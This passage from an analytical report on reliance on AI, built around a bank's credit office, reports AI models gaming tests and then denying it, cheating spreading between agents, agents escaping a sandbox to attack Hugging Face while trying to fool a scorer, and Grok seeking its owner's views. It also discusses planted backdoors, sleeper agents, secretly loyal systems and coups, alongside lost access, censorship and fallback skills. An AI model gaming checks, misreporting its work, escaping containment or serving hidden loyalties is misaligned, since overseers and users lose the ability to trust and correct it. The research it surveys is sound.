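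The rates won't carry over exactly, because cheating depends on the task and the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Strict instructions not to cheat, with a warning that cheating meant failure, reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four showed signs of cheating more when told not to. Asking a system whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it.

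A model can also do well on one kind of safety test and badly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read, but OpenAI's models cheated less. The credit office reads documents from companies that want loans, so it would need a model that both resists hidden instructions and doesn't cheat. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so buyers would benefit if other organisations repeated its tests.

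#### Cheating can spread between agents

Using several agents to check one another may not solve the problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

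If an office's drafting and checking agents share a record, they could therefore fail together from a common cause, without any tampering. Rejecting a bad draft would not be enough to prevent this if the other agents could still read it. Keeping the agents' records separate might help, though some of Vaid's agents also cheated when the record was empty.

### Who was harmed by relying on AI reasoning?

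| Case | What went wrong | Did people rely on bad AI reasoning? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, 2026 | Attackers took over staff computers, credentials and an AI tool | Apparently not | About $6.3 billion stolen |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | A hacker altered an official release | No | None, according to Amazon |
| Pravda network | Chatbots repeated false claims from the web | Possibly, outside the tests | Unknown |
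| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke out of a test | No | A break-in at another company |

The Binance and Amazon Q cases were familiar security failures in which AI tools gave the attackers more reach. The Hugging Face case involved misaligned agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Somebody else's agents harmed Hugging Face, so it could not have protected itself by relying less on AI.

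Only the propaganda case clearly concerns what people believe, and nobody has shown how many people it misled. The best evidence of harm to people who had delegated work comes from users' complaints. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and many describe unwanted actions, such as deleting data, rather than bad advice.

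Case reports like these can't give a rate of harm. The 121 severe incidents would be about one in 8,000 tasks if the agents had done a million tasks, but about one in 8 million if they had done a billion. Many incidents also go unreported, sometimes because the person who noticed has a reason to keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee who ran malicious software during a job interview has to admit to job hunting to report it. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

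## Case reports: control of access and answers by companies and governments

Whoever controls an AI system can cut people off from it or change what it tells them, and governments and companies have recently done both. People who lost access could usually move to a rival system, although the US military took about seven months to replace Anthropic's Claude. Changed answers are more worrying than lost access. Users exposed the crudest changes within days but mostly kept using the systems, and a subtler fault in a Chinese model went unreported for ten months.

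### The US government's ban on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

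According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, even though the second implied that the military needed it.

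Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth also banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions, partly because they reviewed the government's use of different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that this ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence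 work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, civilian agencies could buy Claude again. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reports that Anthropic extended its offer of $1 per user until 31 October.

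The people who used Claude lost access because their own government took it away. The government did not dispute evidence that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

#### How agencies coped

| Agency | What it used Claude for | What happened |
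|---|---|---|
| Treasury | About 100 engineers wrote code with it | They moved easily to OpenAI's and Google's tools |
| State Department | Its chatbot, which thousands of staff use | It switched to an OpenAI model |
| Office of Personnel Management | Early trials of summarising and drafting | It stopped the same day and expected no disruption |
| NASA | One trial chatbot and one planned | It had no clear replacement at first |
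| Defense Department | Intelligence analysis, planning and coding | It took about seven months to leave |

Most of the details about civilian agencies come from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, written within days of the order. Geo News' *US State Department switches to OpenAI* adds that the health department directed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. The State Department had already designed its chatbot to work with several models, and the Treasury's engineers could use another coding assistant in much the same way. These facts support the agency spokesmen's claims that obeying the President was easy, though the spokesmen had an obvious reason to say so.

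The military had built much more on top of Claude. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir, which makes Maven, would have to rebuild parts of it. Developers stood to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data, and some staff went back to Excel for work that Claude had done. Others delayed the switch, hoping that the two sides would settle. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

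The move was faster than that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October, just over a month after the deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The delay was due to the number of systems that contained Claude, according to a Korean summary of the BBC's story, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

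None of these accounts measures whether the military's analysis got better or worse. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, but he also wrote the memo that justified banning Anthropic. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is best.

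A new model may also be riskier at first, even if it is just as good. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to delegate too much to machines, told Scientific American that users would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users, who had learned Claude's weaknesses by trial and error, would be the most exposed.

How hard it was to leave Claude seems to have depended more on what people had built with it than on how often they used it. The credit office could switch in a day if its analysts just typed questions into Claude, but switching might take most of a year if the office had connected Claude to the bank's lending software and a regulator had to approve any replacement. Michael said it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. But most agencies still had other AI systems, so the episode, like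 the suspension of Fable 5, is evidence only about losing one supplier.

### Other ways to lose access

Companies also withhold AI from customers because of where those customers are or who owns them. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned by businesses based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. A credit office in Frankfurt could therefore lose access to Claude because a Chinese bank bought its parent company, even if the office's work had not changed.

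Commercial rivalry can also restrict access to a model. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf's customers had no part in the dispute, and many had chosen the tool because it offered Claude.

A provider may also retire a model that people like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they had lost a working method or even a companion, and within about a day OpenAI promised to restore the model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. On a service of that size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI could reasonably decline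 to maintain an old model indefinitely, but the people who relied on it had no say in when it ended.

Governments can restrict exports as well. A US directive had already made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in the summer of 2026. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes large exemptions:

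- Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs.
- The controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or papers.
- Companies would get simpler licensing for open-source exports.

The draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad. A foreign credit office that had already downloaded a published Chinese model could keep using it, but one that wanted a private copy of an unpublished model might need the Chinese government's permission. The main danger for the office with the published model is that the next version might never be published, so its model would still work but gradually fall behind those its competitors use.

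### Changing what a system says

#### Grok's instructions

xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI, had to explain strange political behaviour by its chatbot Grok several times in 2025. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

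On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and it published the instructions so that outsiders could inspect them.

In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and said an update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The update included an instruction not to worry about offending people who are "politically correct".

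Outsiders can't check who ordered these changes or why. xAI's explanations would still be worrying if true, because they mean that one employee could get around the company's reviews and change what millions of people read.

In a fourth case, also in July 2025, the newly released Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison found nothing in its instructions that told it to do this. xAI said that the model identified itself as an xAI product and searched for the company's or Musk's views in order to match them. A system can come to favour its owner without anyone having asked it to, which makes it hard to tell capture from misalignment.

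#### Chinese limits on answers

China has written its restrictions on AI answers into law. Since August 2023, public generative AI services there have had to uphold "core socialist values" and have been barred from producing content that endangers national unity. A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to test compliance. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones, including some about China's politics and culture.

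The second requirement makes the restrictions less obvious. A model that refuses only a small range of questions can seem normal for months, whereas refusing to discuss China at all would annoy its users. An analyst who uses such a model to assess a furniture maker's debts may never raise a forbidden subject.

But the effects of such training may spread beyond the forbidden subjects. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time. When researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27%, although the location made no difference to the programming task. The user would still get working code, with no indication that anything was wrong. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese rules might have taught it to respond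 badly to certain words, but did not conclude that anyone had intended this.

#### Advertisers and government buyers

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT said. Anthropic responded by promising to keep Claude free of advertising. A recommendation that a company had secretly paid for would be far worse than a labelled advertisement below an answer.

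The US government also uses its buying power to influence AI models' answers. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Suppliers can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke the rules, the supplier must pay for removing the model.

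Disclosure would help users whatever their politics. Neutrality is harder to enforce fairly. Even a model that researchers meant to be neutral shifted people's opinions in experiments by Fisher and colleagues, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideology and leaves officials to judge the rest. A company that wants government business may therefore avoid answers that officials dislike, and training one cautious model for everybody may be cheaper than maintaining a separate one for the government.

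### Systems secretly loyal to a few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a much more extreme form of capture. The head of an AI company, or a few officials, could train AI systems to appear to serve everyone while secretly serving them. Once governments and armies relied on these systems, the group could use them to seize power. The scenario rests on four premises:

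1. AI becomes able to replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a coup normally requires.
2. A few people control the most capable systems closely enough to plant a hidden loyalty.
3. The loyalty survives testing, and the systems pass it on when they help to build their successors.
4. Armies and governments give these systems real power before anyone discovers it.

The first premise matters most, because needing many people's help is one of the main obstacles to a coup. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that somebody exposes it that year is 64% if 20 people are involved and 14% if three are. AI could make the smaller plot possible by doing the work of the other 17.

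#### Could anyone do this, and would tests reveal it?

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic raised a similar fear about a company. Michael warned in his memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it during a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. The appeals court's majority found this fear reasonable. At a hearing in May, one of the court's judges called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

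Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and noted that the government had not explained why the Pentagon's pre-deployment tests would miss hidden biases. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If so, the same suspicion could apply to any supplier that replaced Anthropic.

Experiments suggest testing alone is not a strong defence. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth team failed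 because, like most customers, it could only ask the model questions.

Ordinary tests would probably also miss a rare trigger, just as random rechecks would miss a single false credit report. People inside the company might still find the trigger in the training data, so the number of people allowed to inspect a model matters as much as the number of tests.

There are also good reasons to doubt the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave more time for discovery before the fourth premise came true. Rival companies, courts and armed forces could resist a group that controlled only one company's systems. Present models are also difficult to shape precisely, and a system that could secretly help with a coup would need far more reliable training. Musk complained publicly in June 2025 that Grok was repeating the views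 of established news media, and users noticed the clumsy attempts to change its politics almost at once.

Nobody has found a commercial model with a secret loyalty of this kind. That is only weak reassurance, because a well-hidden one would not have been found either. The laboratory work supports part of the third premise, that a planted behaviour can survive safety training and go undetected in simple tests. It does not show that a model could pursue a complicated plan for years and pass its loyalty on to its successors. The first and fourth premises are mostly predictions about AI systems and institutions that don't yet exist.

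### Do competition and exposure keep owners honest?

The record contains better evidence that owners who cut people off or slant answers are found out than that they lose customers to rivals. The usual reply to these worries is that both will happen.

| Case | How soon people found out | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT loses GPT-4o, August 2025 | At once | Complained, and won it back for six months |
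| Grok told to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Within a week of Grok 3's launch | No known large departure |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | The same day | No known large departure |
| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Within hours | The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI six days later |
| DeepSeek refuses political questions, January 2025 | Within days | Made it the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US |
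| DeepSeek writes less secure code | About ten months after release | Unknown |

The changes that were discovered quickly were all publicly visible. Grok posts in public, where thousands of people can compare its replies, whereas a slanted credit report goes to one bank, which has nothing to compare it with. The list also leaves out undiscovered changes, so the average delay must be longer than it appears here.

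Even well-informed users often had little reason to leave. Most people never ask a chatbot about South Africa or Chinese politics, so bad answers on those subjects don't affect them. Suppose slanted advice costs the credit office $10,000 a year and changing systems would cost $50,000. The office would need five years to recover the cost of switching, so it might sensibly stay. If a thousand offices in the same position stay, together they lose $10 million a year, and the system's owner loses no customers.

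The people harmed may not be the AI system's customers. If a bank refuses a company a loan because of an AI system's slanted report, the company can't switch the bank to another system and will probably never learn which one the bank used. Competition gives the system's owner a reason to satisfy the bank, which may not mind the slant or may even have asked for it.

The Claude dispute shows how competition among suppliers can favour the largest buyer. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its conditions of use, and by September 2026 Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon had kept Grok's supplier even though the chatbot had praised Hitler a year earlier. Whether or not Anthropic's conditions were wise, other suppliers could see that it had lost the Pentagon's business by insisting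 on them.

Competition helps when people lose access to a provider, because they notice immediately and can often switch to another. It helps much less when a government imposes the same limits on every provider in the country. Someone in China who wants an uncensored answer gains little by switching from one approved chatbot to another, and needs a foreign service or a retrained model. DeepSeek published R1's files, which allowed the American company Perplexity to release, within a month, a retrained version that answered the forbidden questions.

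## Fallback skills: evidence from aviation, navigation, hospitals and power grids

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people the rare, hard cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them. The experience of pilots, sailors, hospitals and power companies partly supports her. Fallbacks worked when people had practised them or kept the old equipment, and failed badly when plans relied on skills nobody had taught. Schools and employers have begun to try similar remedies for dependence on AI, but there are few results so far.

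### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. After years of watching, an operator who used to run the plant smoothly by hand may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. He then can't tell whether the oscillation comes from the original fault or from his own mistakes. He also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over.

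An operator who takes over a plant also needs to know what it is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. A credit analyst who inherits a half-finished AI report on the day of the deadline has the same problem, because she hasn't read the accounts.

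Monitoring an automatic system is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The system may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI service does so in an outage, but not when it keeps running and gives bad answers.

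She expected some of these problems to get worse. The first people to supervise automated plants still had the skills from running them by hand, but their successors would not. The most reliable systems might require the most operator training, because they give operators the least practice. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She based her argument on earlier studies and did not test whether these remedies work.

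### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, mostly in aircraft with a computer that works out the route and tracks the plane's progress along it.

They could still steer well. Only two of the 16 ever practised without both the autopilot and the on-screen steering guidance, but during the arrival phase the group did not do detectably worse without them. They had much more trouble with the thinking that the computer normally did for them:

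| Task | Pilots who got it wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final course for landing | 4 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Avoiding a stall warning when every airspeed reading was wrong | 15 |

The pilots usually noticed that something was wrong. All 16 remarked on the faulty altimeter, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, which were working. Similarly, an analyst might notice that an AI report looks odd but send it anyway because she doesn't know what to check next.

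Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. They also found that pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight made more navigation errors, so people may keep some skill by actively following what the automation does. But this is a correlation among 16 people. The study also didn't test the pilots before they started using automation, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

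A credit analyst's work is closer to navigating and diagnosing faults than to steering, so these results are a bad sign for reasoning. But most credit reports can wait an hour, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed.

#### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and the two copilots had to fly by hand.

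The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. But the copilot at the controls raised the nose sharply, and within a minute the plane had left its safe flying range. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The crew never recognised that the plane was stalling. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

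The copilots had never trained in the air for manual handling or unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. The accident is therefore better evidence of skills never learned than of skills lost. BEA also blames the cockpit's design. No message clearly indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the steering guidance on the screen may have led the crew to believe they were doing the right thing.

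The planned response assumed that pilots would first steady the plane, then identify the problem and choose the right procedure. Once the copilots had lost control of the flight path, they couldn't work out what was happening, so the procedure was useless to them. A credit office's plan for AI failures has the same weakness if it begins with someone recognising the failure.

#### How much should pilots fly by hand?

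American rules now require airline pilots to train for manual flight without reliable airspeed readings. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) also advises airlines to let pilots fly entire departures and arrivals by hand on ordinary flights, at least occasionally, when conditions are suitable. It recommends unexpected exercises because pilots know many of the standard ones so well that these may not reveal their true skill. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless good scientific evidence supports them.

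The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) supports practice in training and, when feasible, on normal flights, but advises airlines to assess carefully when it is appropriate. It also credits automation with making flying substantially safer overall. Neither regulator's advice on practice during ordinary flights is binding, and neither regulator states how much practice is enough. Aviation has had decades to work this out, so employers who use AI are unlikely to get a reliable figure soon.

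Even airlines that want pilots to practise flying by hand may discourage it by accident. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines, in which 30% admitted they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents said that pilots avoided flying by hand because the airline's monitoring software might flag their mistakes, and that the least experienced pilots practised least. Similarly, if the credit office ranked analysts by speed and error rate, few would volunteer to write a report without AI.

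### Ships without GPS

The US Navy let a fallback skill, celestial navigation, lapse and then had to rebuild it. Sailors using this method find their position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars above the horizon with a sextant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the Naval Academy dropped its course in 1998 and the fleet ended all training in 2006. Ships' navigators began to learn the method again in 2011, and the academy restored brief lessons in 2015.

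The U.S. Navy had a sensible reason to stop teaching officers to navigate by the stars. Its electronic navigation system was complicated and, as its head of training said in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), "we don't have infinite training time available". The Navy resumed the training partly because an enemy could jam or hack GPS, and partly because officers who understood the basics would be less likely to follow a screen blindly.

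The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy. In an account on gCaptain, an officer on the destroyer USS Benfold admits to being rusty and describes asking four merchant marine cadets to help the crew navigate from Japan to Guam without GPS. Reviving the skill would have been much harder if every academy had dropped it in 1998. Unaided credit analysis will likewise be easier to restore if at least a few offices or universities keep teaching it.

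#### A long voyage by the stars

In February 2022, the navigation team of the assault ship USS Essex guided it more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California without using any electronic aids. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025), who led the five-day voyage, describe it in *Ships must practice celestial navigation*. The ship drifted five miles off its planned track on the first day, then stayed within two miles of it and arrived on time.

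That is an impressive result from a well-prepared crew. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, the sailors had been practising since the start of their deployment. Colleagues elsewhere on the ship tracked its position by GPS, ready to step in if it strayed ten miles. O'Donnell, an instructor who had joined for the voyage, and Chlaupek, the ship's navigator, each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge. Clouds twice forced the crew to wait more than 15 hours to determine the ship's position.

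The fallback was slower and less accurate than GPS, but it was good enough in the middle of an ocean. The credit office could also decide in advance what would be good enough in an outage. For example, it might send the bank a one-page judgment on each urgent loan and write the full report later.

Since 2015, every Navy ship has been required to do a celestial navigation exercise each day, but most crews practise much less. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the Navy's navigation course whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said they had. Most admitted that they gave up celestial navigation first when administrative work piled up.

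The Navy has since lengthened its surface navigation course from five weeks in 2025 to seven in 2026, and ships crossing open ocean must now practise celestial navigation, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. Pass rates among enlisted sailors rose by 17%. Higher pass rates don't show that crews have become better at navigating without GPS, though O'Donnell says crews are more confident and readier to question what their screens show.

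During practice, navigators can check each position they work out against GPS and see how far out they were, which is a big advantage over credit analysts. The office could give its analysts similar feedback by having them practise on old applications, using only the information available at the time, and then showing them what happened.

### Hospitals without computers

When hospitals lose their computers, staff write notes and orders on paper, carry results by hand and often send ambulances elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two emergency departments near a group of San Diego hospitals that suffered a month-long attack in 2021. Ransomware is malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. The two departments were not attacked themselves, but their ambulance arrivals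 rose by 35%, the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47.

The attacked hospitals therefore relied partly on neighbouring hospitals with working computers. A fault that hits many hospitals at once removes some of that help. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully and colleagues (2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined, although more than half of the affected services returned within six hours. They measured which services were reachable over the internet, so they couldn't tell whether patients were harmed. CrowdStrike disputed the findings.

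The evidence of harm from ransomware is stronger. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared older Americans who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients at other times. About 4 in 100 died in hospital during an attack, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. Hospitals had paper to fall back on, but this was still a failure of an essential service, the most serious of the four grades of harm.

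These studies don't separate hospitals that had rehearsed working on paper from those that hadn't, so they are better evidence of the harm from losing computers than of the value of practice. They may also understate how much losing AI could impair medical reasoning. In these failures, doctors lost records and test results but could still make a diagnosis. If an AI system had been making the diagnoses for years, its failure could leave doctors without that information and less able to interpret whatever they still had.

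### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off the electricity to nearly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. They also wiped parts of the power companies' computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) records that one company lost 30 substations for three hours.

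Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the companies' operators disconnected the infected computers from the grid and crews drove to substations to restore power by hand. E&E News reported that the recovery was complete within six hours and attributed it to manual controls that had survived from Soviet times. A more modern grid without those controls might have taken longer to restart.

This was the most successful of these fallbacks in a real emergency, but we can learn the least from it about reasoning. The crews knew at once that the power was off, and they could see whether closing a switch had restored it. An analyst who takes over from a faulty AI system gets no such confirmation. The case is more useful as a reminder to keep the old equipment, which for the credit office means original accounts, blank templates and written instructions that analysts can reach without the AI system.

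### Practising without AI

A supervised exam gives students a reason to learn to work unaided and shows whether they can. The ACCA, an international accountancy body based in Britain, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because it had become too hard to stop candidates cheating, including with AI. The University of Sydney has divided its assessments into supervised ones, where teachers can prohibit AI, and open ones, where students can use it.

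The ALEKS results show that unsupervised scores can hide a decline in what students can do alone, so it matters whether a test is supervised. It is too early to know whether more supervised exams will make students learn more. An exam taken at 22 also doesn't show what an analyst can do at 40. Airlines keep testing their pilots because early results don't guarantee later ability.

**AI-free practice at work.** The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that, through 2026, worries about declining critical thinking would push half of organisations to require AI-free skills tests. The colonoscopy studies offer some evidence on whether regular practice preserves skills, because the Polish and Japanese doctors kept doing some examinations without AI. The results were mixed, which suggests that regular unaided work may not be enough.

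Getting people to practise may be harder than deciding how much practice they need. Many of the programmers METR tried to recruit were unwilling to do half their tasks without AI, even for pay, and the Navy's sailors skipped a compulsory exercise. The credit office would probably have to set aside time for analysts to write reports without AI and reduce their other work to match.

**Drills without AI.** In a drill, the office would turn off its AI for a day or two, preferably without warning, and record the number and quality of the reports its analysts finished. Software companies have long tested their systems in a similar way. Netflix, for example, built a program that shuts down the company's servers at random to check that the service keeps running.

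The closest published evidence on people is the South Korean diary study. Its participants found out which tasks they could no longer do comfortably without AI, but they had time to prepare, unlike people in a surprise drill.

Turning AI off tests only for visible failures. To test for silent ones, the office could plant errors in AI drafts and count how many the analysts caught, removing the rest before any report reached the bank. Casner and colleagues did something similar when they secretly disabled the warnings that tell pilots about instrument faults. Their results suggest that the office should vary the errors, because practice with a few familiar ones may not help analysts catch others.

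**Assistants designed to teach.** OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that guides students with questions, though they can turn it off when they want an answer. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 194 physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much in a lesson with a specially designed AI tutor as in a well-taught class, and usually in less time. The test followed the lesson immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how much they remembered months later. GPT Tutor, by contrast, didn't improve Turkish students' exam scores.

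An AI assistant that teaches is harder to fit into paid work, where the goal is usually to finish the task. As a compromise, analysts could write down their own judgment before they see the AI's. That would probably address Bainbridge's warning that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. But it wouldn't fully protect them against bad advice. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer, and some still gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong.

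### When does practice pay for itself?

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of skill decay, that the credit office produces 100 units a year with AI. Without it, the office would produce at a rate of 80 if its analysts stayed in practice and 47 if they didn't. Suppose also that working unaided 5% of the time is enough to stay in practice. This practice reduces output by 1 unit a year (5% of the difference between 100 and 80).

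| Share of the year without AI | Output if analysts never practise | Output if they practise 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| 3% | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| 10% | 94.7 | 97.1 |
| 50% | 73.5 | 89.5 |

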